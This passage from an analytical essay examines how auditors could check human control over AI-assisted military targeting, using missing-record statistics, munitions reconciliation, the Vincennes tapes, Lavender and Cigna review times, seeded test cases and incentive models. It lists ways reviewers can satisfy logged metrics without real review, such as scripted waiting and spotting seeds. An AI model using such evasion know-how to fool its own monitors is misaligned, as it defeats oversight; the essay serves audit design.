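Mu and colleagues first tried this on a monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey. People suspected that someone had deliberately shut it down during the "Bridgegate" traffic jam of 2013, which officials had caused by closing lanes to the George Washington Bridge. The monitor's sampling rate was 33 per cent lower on alert days. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that behaved similarly.

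Looking for clusters matters because so many tests will produce false alarms. The EPA's preliminary screening in 2022 found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle monitors were missing more data on high-pollution days, but a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would flag about 67 by chance, even if nobody had tampered with the data. Mu and colleagues used statistical methods designed for large numbers of tests, which makes their 14 areas more persuasive than the EPA's 79 monitors. The 14 areas are still not proof of intent, since the hot weather that produces smog could also break equipment.

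The same test would work on engagement logs. Suppose 50 of a brigade's 400 attacks were rated high-risk for civilians beforehand, and 40 of the 400 have no record.

| | Attacks | Missing records | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 50 | 20 | 40 per cent |
| Other | 350 | 20 | 5.7 per cent |
| All | 400 | 40 | 10 per cent |

If the gaps had nothing to do with risk, about 10 per cent of the high-risk attacks, or five, would lack a record. The chance of getting 20 or more is

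P(*X* ≥ 20) = Σ C(40, *k*) × C(360, 50 − *k*) / C(400, 50), for *k* from 20 to 40

Here *X* is the number of high-risk attacks without a record, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The probability is less than one in a billion, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation.

The test is much weaker for small units. If a crew has five high-risk attacks and two lack records, the share missing is the same 40 per cent. But with a normal loss rate of 10 per cent, about one honest crew in twelve would lose at least two of its five records by chance.

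The test also needs a source for its risk ratings. For strikes planned in advance, American forces already use a computer to estimate how many civilians will be harmed. But Khan reports that most strikes in Iraq and Syria were "dynamic", meaning that crews found and hit the target within minutes or hours, and these often relied on a quick look at the video. A unit that knew about the test could also stop rating attacks as high-risk. It would be safer for the auditor to calculate the rating afterwards from facts the unit cannot change, such as the population of the neighbourhood and the time of day.

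A forecast will also miss some cheating. If a crew expects an ordinary attack, sees children in the wreckage and then destroys the record, the missing record will belong to an attack that was forecast as low-risk. An auditor could look for such cases by comparing the missing records with later reports of civilian deaths. Collecting the hashes quickly would also expose the loss.

### Jamming and other innocent causes

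Chance is not the only innocent explanation for the brigade's missing records. High-risk attacks might happen mostly in cities near the front, where the enemy also does most of its jamming. An auditor should therefore compare attacks that faced similar jamming. The same 40 missing records could be distributed like this:

| | Missing among high-risk attacks | Missing among other attacks |
|---|---|---|
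| Heavy jamming | 19 of 38 | 11 of 22 |
| Little or no jamming | 1 of 12 | 9 of 328 |

In both groups, half of the records are missing under heavy jamming, and very few are missing under little or no jamming. Jamming would explain nearly all the missing records, and accusing the brigade of hiding its worst attacks would be a mistake. If instead the overall loss rates were the same but only 15 of the 50 high-risk attacks had faced heavy jamming, jamming would account for eight or nine of the 20 missing records, leaving at least 11 to explain.

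The brigade's account of how much jamming there was should be checked against reports from neighbouring units, because jamming usually affects everyone in the area. Jamming also explains only some gaps in the records. A jammed link can stop a drone from receiving a code or sending video, but it should not erase what the control station recorded of its own screen and commands. If the station's record is missing as well, the brigade needs another explanation, such as a fire or a broken disk.

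### Making missing records visible and costly

The simplest remedy is for the firing mechanism to give each launch the next serial number. If the log jumps from 211 to 213, the auditor knows that number 212 is missing. Like a chain of hashes, numbering does not reveal entries missing from the end of the log, so the weapon should also report its latest number regularly. Numbering also does not reveal attacks by a weapon that nobody registered.

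Munitions provide a separate count. Over any period:

munitions used = opening stock + deliveries − closing stock − losses

Suppose a unit starts the month with 120 missiles, receives 80, ends with 50 and reports that three were damaged. It must have fired 147. If its logs show only 139 launches, eight missiles are unaccounted for. The unit would find it awkward to hide the difference, because it needs replacements for the missiles it fires, and the supply officers who send them are not responsible for how it used them.

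The logs have to list every munition for this to work. American and allied aircraft used 4,729 bombs and missiles in nearly 1,000 strikes in Iraq and Syria in 2019, or almost five per strike, so counting strikes alone could leave many munitions unrecorded. Central Command first said the aircraft at Baghuz had dropped one 500-pound and two 2,000-pound bombs, then said all three weighed 500 pounds and that its press office had made a mistake. The squadron's stock records should have been enough to settle quickly which bombs were used.

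Stock records are less useful for cheap attack drones. Each drone is its own munition, so launches are easy to count, but many drones crash or lose contact before they reach a target. A unit could therefore record an embarrassing attack as a lost drone. An auditor should check whether a unit reports far more losses than neighbouring units, and whether those losses cluster in places where people report civilian deaths.

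Some auditors already check logs against independent records. The Victorian Auditor-General's *Managing Body-Worn Cameras* (2022) compared data from Australian police cameras with dispatch records of which officers attended each job. An army could check its logs against flight plans, radar tracks and requests for air support. Ideally, different commands would keep these records, so that a unit would need help from several of them to hide an attack.

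A missing record should count against the unit that was supposed to keep it. If 360 of the brigade's 400 logs survive and all show human approval, it should report 90 per cent, not 100. Similarly, when some air quality monitoring sites have too many gaps in their data, the EPA can fill them with the highest values the site has reported, so that skipping a bad day does not make the air look cleaner.

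The Human Rights Commission in Suffolk County, New York, found 83 incidents in a year in which police officers had failed to activate their cameras. It objected when internal investigators called complaints unsubstantiated because the video was missing. Newsday reports that the investigators have agreed to treat a failure to activate a camera as a separate allegation.

This rule would punish some honest crews unless they could clear themselves with outside evidence, such as a neighbouring unit's record of the same jamming. It may also be too weak for the worst cases. A crew whose video shows them killing a family would rather fail the check than face trial. Any unexplained gap in the records of a high-risk attack should therefore lead to an investigation of the attack itself, using wreckage, witnesses and other people's cameras.

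## Logged approval without real review

Suppose a brigade has kept every record of its 400 attacks. All the hashes match, and every log shows that a person approved the attack. An auditor still cannot tell how many of the attacks were approved by someone who had not examined the target.

With enough time and safety, someone could have searched the ground in Vietnam and found many of the enemy dead. An auditor cannot directly check what an operator understood when he approved an action. Even the operator may remember it wrongly, so the auditor has to infer it from what the operator did at his console.

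A good engagement log shows the operator's queries, such as whether he enlarged an image or opened the intelligence behind a recommendation, as well as the images, warnings, times and rejections. The queries are much better evidence that he did not review a case than that he did. An operator who never opened a file of intercepted calls almost certainly did not read it, unless a colleague showed him a printout, but one who opened it may not have read it either.

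### The USS Vincennes tapes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded on tape both radar data and what operators did at their consoles. The Navy immediately sent the tapes to one of its laboratories under a documented chain of custody.

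Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, compared the tapes with what the crew remembered and with the message the ship had sent after the attack (*Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, 1988).

| | The ship's message | The tapes, when the first missile left |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet | 12,950 feet |
| Direction | Descending | Climbing |
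| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Transponder | A military code that the crew associated with F-14s, and a general code | A general code only |

Several of the crew remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, and one told the investigators that he could not get the number out of his mind. The tapes record that altitude only after a missile had hit the airliner and it was falling. Some of the men may have remembered a real reading but thought it came earlier than it did.

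The public heard this version before the tapes showed it was wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first said that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour. Sailors on a nearby frigate had seen it climbing, but without the tapes there would have been only the two crews' conflicting accounts.

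The recordings also helped to show what individual operators could have known. Anyone who selected an aircraft saw its altitude on a small display at his console. The sailor who kept calling out that the aircraft was descending had a display that would have shown it climbing. The captain's air defence adviser passed the warning on without checking his own display. The captain was concentrating on the gunboats, and his large screens could not show altitude in real time. A log containing only his order to fire would have included none of this information.

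Even these tapes were incomplete. The investigators accepted that a separate device on the ship had picked up the military code once, perhaps from an aircraft on the ground at the Iranian airfield. The main system never held that code for the airliner, because it did not always take in readings from the device. An auditor who relied on the tapes alone might therefore have concluded that the operator imagined the code, so a record of the "data displayed" has to cover every display.

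The tapes showed the airliner's altitude but not why the captain fired, and three officers with the same evidence assessed his decision differently. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that this report alone had decided the matter. Fogarty concluded that the captain had acted prudently on the information he used, but might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system.

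### About 20 seconds per target

The Vincennes crew believed one another instead of the machine, which was right. Israeli officers have described the opposite problem in Gaza, where they approved a machine's suggestions with very little checking.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender in +972 Magazine, based on the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) explains that Lavender combines data about a person and suggests whether he belongs to Hamas. According to Fortune's summary of the investigation (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, and its list of potential targets at one point reached 37,000 people.

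One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. Utrecht University quotes him as saying he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to Longreads (2024), the 20 seconds were only for confirming that the target was male.

The officers also said that Lavender was about 90 per cent accurate. If that was true of the whole list at its peak, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. Checking that each target was male would remove any women among them, but not a man whom the software had wrongly linked to Hamas, even if the reviewer looked at the same photograph for longer.

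The Israeli military rejected this account in its reply to the Guardian. It said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives, and that the system in question is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the military may attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

The two sides clearly disagree about what Lavender is, but they may disagree less about the checking, because the military described what its directives require and the officer described what he did. American officers who invented the dates of counselling sessions were also clearly required by regulation to hold them.

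The 20-second figure comes from one unnamed officer, so it is not an average for the army. Fortune could not verify the accounts, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully judge them without access to the military's systems. Logs could settle much of the dispute by showing how long each case was open before someone approved it and whether the analyst had looked at any of the underlying intelligence.

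More recent work mostly builds on the same testimony. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) argues that Israel and the United States both give people formal authority to veto each AI recommendation but arrange the work so that real control is unlikely. The paper relies largely on press reports and legal commentary. The experiments it describes tested how language models behaved in simulated crises, including nuclear ones, not how well people check a list of targets. It is therefore more useful for explaining nominal review than for showing how common it is.

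### About 1.2 seconds per claim

Better figures come from health insurance. Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, has a system called PxDx that compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If company policy does not cover that combination, the system sends the claim to a Cigna doctor, who can sign the denial.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal company documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 denials would have taken about 100 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours.

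The average probably makes it look as if doctors reviewed claims more individually than they did. Doctors signed denials in batches, and a former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took about ten seconds. That is 0.2 seconds per claim, which is too short to read one. An auditor who divides the time for a batch by the number of cases in it will get a review time per case even if the reviewer opened none of them.

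Every month, Cigna sent its medical directors a spreadsheet showing how many PxDx cases each had handled. The company made these spreadsheets to track the doctors' output, but they became some of the best evidence against it once reporters saw them.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which Cigna filed with the patients suing it, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors approved denials after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant policy and other basic information. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

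Comparing two codes with a written policy need not take long, as the company says, but Alan Muney, whose team built the system, told ProPublica that PxDx cases were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". The court dismissed the patients' main claim and let others go ahead. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, and the court had scheduled the trial for November 2027.

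A reviewer who compares the codes perfectly can still approve a bad decision. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although it would have been hard to document one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been medically necessary.

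Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. Its doctors would therefore have heard about few of their mistakes, and a low number of successful appeals would have been weak evidence of the quality of their reviews. Complaints are an even weaker check on targeting, because the people killed cannot complain and their relatives may not know which unit to complain to.

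### Why reviewers stop checking

Automation bias would make nominal review likely even if nobody wanted to cheat. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* links this bias to complacency. If the software is right nine times in ten, most checks find nothing wrong, and a reviewer can easily start to feel that the next check is a waste of time.

Experiments outside war have found that people can rely too much on automated aids. In a simulated flight task that Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 1999, people with an automated aid missed far more of the events that the aid failed to flag than people with only their instruments did. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn later tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military identification task. People with a little knowledge of AI tended to trust its advice too much, while those with the least knowledge were slightly inclined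 to distrust it. These adults were members of the public, so trained operators may behave differently.

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* adds that operators get tired during long watches and may receive more information than they can absorb. If the screen also hides the software's uncertainty, their power to intervene becomes "more symbolic than substantive". It also argues that designers and commanders often have more influence than the operator, which seems right. A bad review score may therefore be the fault of whoever designed the screen or set the workload.

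An auditor should not treat a high rejection rate as a sign of good judgement, because overruling the machine is sometimes a mistake. The crew of the USS Vincennes might have saved 290 people if they had believed their displays.

### When the metrics become targets

An auditor who saw review times of 1.2 or 20 seconds in a log would have good reason to investigate. But review time becomes a less useful measure once reviewers know they will be judged by it. They can easily satisfy each of the obvious human-control metrics without real review.

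| Requirement | How to meet it without examining the target | What might reveal this |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded approval for every attack | Approve every case | Nothing in this figure, because the approvals are genuine |
| A minimum review time | Wait, or leave several cases open at once | Review times that add up to more than the length of the shift |
| A minimum rejection rate | Reject cases at random, or reject targets the unit never meant to attack | Rejections that have nothing to do with the strength of the evidence |
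| All relevant information on the screen | Have the software open every window automatically | Images that nobody enlarges and files that nobody scrolls through |
| A maximum number of attacks per operator | Add names to the duty roster | Operators who log in and then do nothing |

Suppose an operator opens ten cases together, waits a minute and approves them all. The log will show ten reviews of 60 seconds each, although he had an average of only six seconds for each case. An auditor can catch this by counting overlapping time only once.

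Operators who wait out the minimum review time without reviewing anything are harder to catch. If the minimum is 30 seconds and most approvals arrive between 30 and 32 seconds, the operators are probably just waiting for the time to pass. But they could vary the delay, or have a short program do it for them. The auditor might then require them to scroll through the files, but the program could do that too. Such rules make cheating more laborious, but they also add unnecessary steps for honest operators.

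Sealing the log does not help, because all these figures are accurate, like the South Vietnamese patrols' counts of searched fishing boats.

### Two reviewers with the same rejection rate

Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects 70 of the wrong ones and 45 of the 900 right ones. A careless reviewer knows that headquarters expects a rejection rate of about 11.5 per cent, so he rejects that share at random.

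| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 70 | About 12 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 45 | About 103 |
| Total rejected | 115 | 115 |
| Rejection rate | 11.5 per cent | 11.5 per cent |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 30 | About 88 |

The careless reviewer approves almost three times as many wrong targets as the careful one, but their rejection rates are identical. If he also waits as long as the careful reviewer before each decision, their review times will match too. The auditor could tell them apart by finding out which 100 recommendations were wrong, but in a war this may take months of investigation or be impossible.

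### Seeded test cases

A seeded test case avoids this problem because the auditor knows the correct answer in advance. The auditor mixes the case in with ordinary ones without telling the reviewer, then checks whether the reviewer gets it right.

Suppose the auditor adds 50 false targets to the 1,000 real recommendations. The careful reviewer, who rejects 70 per cent of wrong recommendations, should catch about 35 of them, and the careless one about six. Chance will shift these numbers by a few, but is very unlikely to close the gap.

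A smaller test is much less reliable. If the auditor adds only five false targets and requires each reviewer to catch at least two, the careless reviewer will pass about one time in ten, and the careful one will fail about one time in 33. A large targeting centre may easily fit fifty false targets into a month of work, but a small crew might take a year to see that many.

The auditor should also seed valid targets. Otherwise someone who rejects everything will get a perfect score. With *d* and *f* again standing for the shares of wrong and right targets that the reviewer rejects, a simple score is

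*s* = *d* − *f*

The careful reviewer scores 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65, and the careless one scores 0.115 − 0.115 = 0. Rejecting everything also scores 1 − 1 = 0, and approving everything scores 0 − 0 = 0. A reviewer who never looks at the cases can choose any rejection rate but will still score zero on average, so the score is much harder to game than the rejection rate.

Seeds can also help the auditor to estimate how often the software is wrong. If *r* is the rejection rate for real cases, rearranging the earlier formula gives the share of wrong recommendations:

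*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

For the careful reviewer, *p* is (0.115 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or 10 per cent, which is correct. The auditor can calculate this without knowing which real targets were wrong. For the careless reviewer, the denominator is zero because random decisions don't depend on whether a target is wrong. The estimate also depends on the seeds being about as hard to spot as the software's real mistakes.

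### Fake weapons in airport luggage

Airports have used seeded cases for more than twenty years. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software shows a message that it was a test and removes the picture. If the screener misses it, the software shows a notice of the miss and records it.

The main reason to do this is that real bombs are extremely rare, and people are bad at finding things they hardly ever see. In a laboratory experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

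Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in 2007 that many such misses were hasty key presses, because the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer. But Wolfe's group later found that newly trained airport screeners also missed more threats when threats were rare. Seeds should therefore help keep reviewers alert as well as measure them, especially if the software seldom makes mistakes.

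Seeded images test only how well airport screeners read X-ray images. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover government testers had carried fake weapons or explosives past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Such a test also covers the search of the passenger and the staff's response. Similarly, an analyst may be excellent at spotting false targets on a screen while the rest of the brigade ignores his rejections.

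It also matters who runs the tests. The GAO reported in 2016 that the Transportation Security Administration, which runs the American checkpoints, had incomplete results from its projected images. Screeners had also performed worse in covert tests run by an outside contractor than in those run by the agency's own airport staff.

### Recognisable seeds and advance warning

A seeded false target works as a test only if it looks like an ordinary case. Suppose the careless reviewer notices that 40 of the 50 false targets use old satellite images. He can reject those 40 and keep guessing on the other ten, catching about 41 in total, more than the 35 the careful reviewer catches.

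Targeting cases are probably harder to fake than luggage scans. A picture of a gun has to fit into one X-ray image, but a false target may need video, a map position, intercepted calls and a plausible history. The shadows in the video have to match the time of day, and a colleague may know that no drone was flying there.

Auditors could test the seeds by asking experienced analysts to pick them out from real cases. If the analysts do better than chance, the seeds are not realistic enough. Auditors should also replace the seeds regularly, because people will remember unusual cases and tell others about them.

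Real mistakes from past operations would make the most convincing seeded errors, but they would include only mistakes that somebody discovered. If the software regularly confuses two kinds of vehicle and nobody has noticed, the seeded errors will not test whether reviewers catch that confusion, and the reviewers' scores will be too high.

Advance warning can spoil even well-designed planted test cases. In April 2006, the Transportation Security Administration's headquarters emailed airport security staff a description of people who appeared to be testing checkpoints, so anyone who read it knew whom to look out for. Test cases should therefore appear at random times throughout the year, because careless reviewers can be careful for the few days of an inspection week.

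The person who chooses the seeds also needs some independence from the unit. Otherwise he can choose easy ones, or decide after a bad result that a false target was a reasonable one to attack. The auditor can prevent him from changing the answers by giving an outside body a hash of them before the test starts. Preventing him from choosing easy seeds is harder, because someone outside the force has to see the cases to judge their difficulty, and armed forces will not readily show their intelligence to outsiders.

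### Keeping false targets away from live weapons

When an airport screener misses a projected gun, the bag's owner boards as usual, but someone may attack a false target that a military reviewer approves. In the example, the careful reviewer would approve 15 of the 50 false targets and the careless one about 44, so the system must stop every one of these approvals before it reaches a weapon.

Some part of the system therefore has to track which cases are seeds without revealing them to the reviewer. A mistake in that part could send a missile to a false target, or block a real attack that soldiers urgently need. The safest design would keep that part separate from the reviewer's software and require a second confirmation before any approved target goes to the people who fire.

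Seeding therefore suits some kinds of review much better than others. An analyst who checks a list of names hours before any strike could receive false names without much danger, but putting a fake aircraft on a warship's radar during a battle would be indefensible. The captain of the Vincennes had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he was already dealing with gunboats. Crews in that position can be tested only in exercises, where they know nobody will die.

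Seeds are also less useful for questions that have no agreed answer for an auditor to put in a sealed file. A seed can test whether a reviewer notices that a truck is an ambulance, but it is much less useful for testing whether he gives the right weight to the civilians in the house next door, because competent lawyers may disagree about what that weight should be.

For real cases, an auditor could ask a second person to review a random sample without seeing the first decision, then count the recommendations that both reviewers rejected. In the earlier example, that count would be about 51 of the 1,000 recommendations for two careful reviewers who made their mistakes independently, but only about 13 for two careless reviewers who each rejected 11.5 per cent at random. The auditor can see this difference without knowing which targets were wrong.

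The second review has to be independent, because two people who trust the same misleading image will reach the same wrong conclusion. On the Vincennes, three other crew members supported the report that the airliner was descending, and investigators could not establish whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

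## Career incentives and command pressure under automatic logging

In Vietnam, officers inflated body counts because their promotions depended on them and headquarters kept asking for more. Automatic logging stops a unit from writing its own record, but the operator still answers to a superior who has his own career to consider. A reviewer who misses most of his seeded test cases may be careless, or he may have a commander who wants forty targets by noon.

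### Rewarding only what the log can measure

Economists have a standard model of what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduces it with the example of schoolteachers. Teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores may teach more of what the test covers and do less to encourage curiosity or clear writing. The reward affects how teachers divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

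An operator who reviews targets has a similar choice. Let *t*₁ be the effort he puts into things the log measures, such as clearing the queue and keeping each case open for the required time. Let *t*₂ be the effort he puts into working out whether the target is really what the software takes it for. If his superiors reward the two at rates *a*₁ and *a*₂, and both are equally tiring, he gains

*a*₁*t*₁ + *a*₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

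where *C* is what the total effort costs him. He will work on both tasks only if *a*₁ = *a*₂. Suppose he earns two points a minute for the measured task and nothing for the other. An hour split evenly earns him 60 points, while an hour spent entirely on the measured task earns 120 and is no more tiring. Since nobody can measure *t*₂, *a*₂ is zero, and the only way to get both kinds of work is to make *a*₁ zero as well.

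Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without any bonus, and that someone on a fixed wage is willing to divide that work as his employer asks. This is plausible for operators, since most of them presumably do not want to kill the wrong person. A reward for speed could therefore make a conscientious operator worse at his job.

In this version of the model, measuring *t*₁ more accurately does not help, because rewarding review times still draws effort away from examining the target. Accurate logs could make the problem worse, because a commander who trusts a figure may be more willing to base promotions on it.

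The model is less discouraging when doing one task makes the other easier. For example, an operator who has to enlarge an image before approving a strike may notice a child in it, in which case rewarding the measured task also improves the unmeasured one. Some of the best evidence on whether this happens often enough to matter comes from truck drivers.

### The truckers' electronic logs

American truck drivers may drive up to 11 hours in a 14-hour working day and must then take 10 hours off. For decades they recorded their hours in paper logbooks, which made violations easy to hide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020). Since December 2017, nearly all have had to use an electronic device that connects to the engine and records driving time. The Department of Transportation had predicted this would prevent 1,844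 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested whether it did. According to a summary by the University of Arkansas, where Balthrop worked, they used four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. They compared small firms with eight large ones that had installed the devices years earlier, so the new rule should have changed little for the large firms.

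Truck drivers obeyed the limits on hours much better after electronic logging became mandatory. In MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, Scott and his co-authors report that the most serious violations fell by about 36 per cent soon after the rule took effect, and by more than half once strict enforcement began in April 2018. Inspectors found an intentional violation in 10.6 per cent of inspections of independent owner-operators before the rule, and in 6.0 per cent under strict enforcement.

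Crashes did not fall. Owner-operators had 11.6 per cent more crashes a week in 2018 than in the same part of 2017, while large carriers' crashes hardly changed. The researchers allowed for freight volumes, which might have explained the rise, and for the number of carriers, and still found no improvement at small firms relative to large ones. They were less sure that crashes had actually increased.

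Drivers also committed more violations such as speeding, following too closely and changing lanes too often. Unsafe driving violations that inspectors recorded among owner-operators rose by more than 43 per cent, from an average of 248 a week in 2017 to 356 in 2018. The increase was 18.6 per cent for firms with two to six trucks and 6.5 per cent for large carriers. The University of Arkansas reports a smaller increase of 26 per cent for firms with one truck. That figure is probably the better estimate of the rule's effect because it comes from the comparison with the control group.

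The likely reason is that carriers typically pay drivers by the mile. A driver who could no longer work an illegal extra hour could recover some of the lost pay by driving faster. Drivers also lose unpaid time while warehouses load and unload their trucks. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that this costs each driver $1,300 to $1,500 a year. Some drivers also said that dispatchers' schedules had forced them to break the limits. The electronic log did not address the pay, the waiting or the schedules.

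The study covers less than nine months under the new rule, and drivers may have adapted since. It also does not prove that speeding cancelled out the benefits of more rest, because tiredness may cause fewer serious crashes than the government had assumed. Still, the logged behaviour improved a great deal without the fall in crashes the government wanted.

An operator under pressure for more targets could respond in much the same way. Suppose his commander expects 60 cases an hour, and an inspectorate raises the minimum review time from 20 seconds to 45. The time he has per case for everything outside the logged review, such as phoning the analyst who had followed the target, falls from 40 seconds to 15. The log will show longer reviews, but he may know less about each target. The inspectorate's rule would help only if the commander also expected fewer cases.

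### Points for strikes in Ukraine

Ukraine already combines machine records with strong rewards. Under its ePoints system, drone units earn points for killing or incapacitating Russian soldiers and destroying equipment, then exchange those points for more drones in an online government marketplace. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). About 95 per cent of drone units had joined by April 2026 (The Kyiv Independent, 2026). A leaderboard ranks the units, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Defense Ministry rewards bonuses to drone units based on battlefield results* (2026) reports a total of 820,000 targets hit in the previous year.

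This is much harder to falsify than a body count that an officer reports by radio. It also helps Ukraine send scarce drones to the units that use them well. But units have a strong reason to raise the count, because points buy the weapons they need to survive and the leadership has set a target for it. In January 2026 President Zelensky said Russian losses should reach about 50,000 a month. Officials said drones killed or incapacitated more than 35,200 Russians in April.

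The points for each target also influence what units attack. Mykhailo Fedorov, now the defence minister, said that raising the award for an infantryman from two points to six had doubled the number killed in one month, according to Euromaidan Press's summary of a *Politico* report. Points may not explain the whole increase. The head of the agency that devised the system told *The Washington Post* that Russia had pulled its equipment back from the front and was relying more on small groups of infantry, which would have given drone crews more soldiers to attack.

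*Updated e-Points system*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists rewards for drone strikes, reconnaissance, ground robots, snipers and air defence, but none for deciding against a strike. In the economists' model, the reward for confirmed hits (*a*₁) is high, and the reward for the care a pilot takes before attacking (*a*₂) appears to be zero. An army that wanted to measure human control would have to consider how such rewards affect that control, though they do not prove that Ukrainian pilots are careless.

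### What commanders still control

Fedorov changed what drone units did without altering any videos. Commanders make many other decisions that affect human-control metrics while every engagement log remains accurate.

| Decision | How it can affect the results | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A shorter minimum review time lets more reviews pass | The threshold in force before the attacks |
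| Category | Urgent strikes become exempt from normal review | Logs of all attacks, including exempt ones |
| Staffing | Fewer reviewers handle the same queue | Duty rosters and cases per reviewer |
| Tempo | A quota leaves less time for each case | Orders that set quotas or deadlines |
| Classification | Outsiders see only the better periods | An auditor with clearance to see the rest |
| Access to the log | Superiors press slow operators to speed up | A record of who opened which logs |

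Thresholds are the easiest part of a metric to change. Suppose a brigade logs 400 reviews, of which 300 lasted at least 60 seconds and 390 lasted at least 20. With a 60-second minimum, the brigade complies in 75 per cent of cases. If headquarters lowers the minimum to 20 seconds, compliance rises to 97.5 per cent, although no operator has done anything differently. The F-117 wing did something similar when it relaxed its definition of a hit during the 1991 war.

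Staffing and tempo together determine how much attention each case can get:

average time per case = operators × length of shift / number of cases

Four operators on an eight-hour shift can spend an average of two minutes on each of 960 cases. If the commander moves two of them to other work and doubles the number of cases, the average falls to 30 seconds. Every operator can still meet a 30-second minimum, so that metric can show full compliance before and after the change. An auditor who looks only at individual reviews will miss that the commander's decision cut the time available for each case.

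The force should therefore seal rosters, quotas and thresholds the same way as the engagement logs, so that nobody can rewrite them after a bad attack. This would not capture all the pressure, because a commander can phone to ask why a shift is going so slowly. Auditors would have to interview operators in private to learn about such calls.

An outsider cannot judge how strongly rewards influence a unit's decisions without knowing what the unit earns for each kind of attack. The Washington Post reports that Ukraine keeps the point values for each type of target secret, although Fedorov has published some of them. Ukraine has good military reasons for this secrecy, since Russia could use the list to work out which of its soldiers are most at risk.

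Who can see the log also matters, because commanders can use it to manage their staff. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* argues that companies built their own surveillance of drivers on the truckers' mandate, since they had to buy the devices anyway. A brigade could likewise rank its operators by cases per hour, as Cigna did with its doctors. Hiding individual speeds from commanders would reduce the pressure to work fast, but commanders need some access to the logs to train people and investigate mistakes. One compromise would let them open the log of a particular attack but not rank operators by speed.

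### Outside monitors with something to sell

Moving the logs to an outside body removes them from the chain of command, but its staff may still want something from the force. China's air monitors carried a similar risk after they were automated. Reported pollution rose by about 35 per cent, but city governments still ran the stations and could spray water near them to lower the readings.

In 2016 the central government handed the operation of almost 1,500 stations to six private firms. It divided the cities into 12 lots, gave each firm two, and did not let one firm win both lots in the same province. It also paid the firms itself, so they would not depend on the cities for their fees.

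But it did not stop the cities from giving the firms other work. The six firms also sold equipment and services that cities needed for their own local monitoring stations. In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) collected 431 such contracts from 2015 to 2018 and tested whether cities began to favour the firm that monitored them over the other five.

After the reform, some cities favoured the firms assigned to monitor them. Among pairs of cities and firms that signed at least one contract during the four years, the chance of signing one in a given quarter was 12.5 per cent before the reform. Afterwards it rose by 16.6 percentage points more for a city's assigned monitor than for other firms. Across all possible pairs, the extra increase was 1.2 points on a base of 0.9 per cent. Only 34 of 291 cities gave their monitor a contract after the reform.

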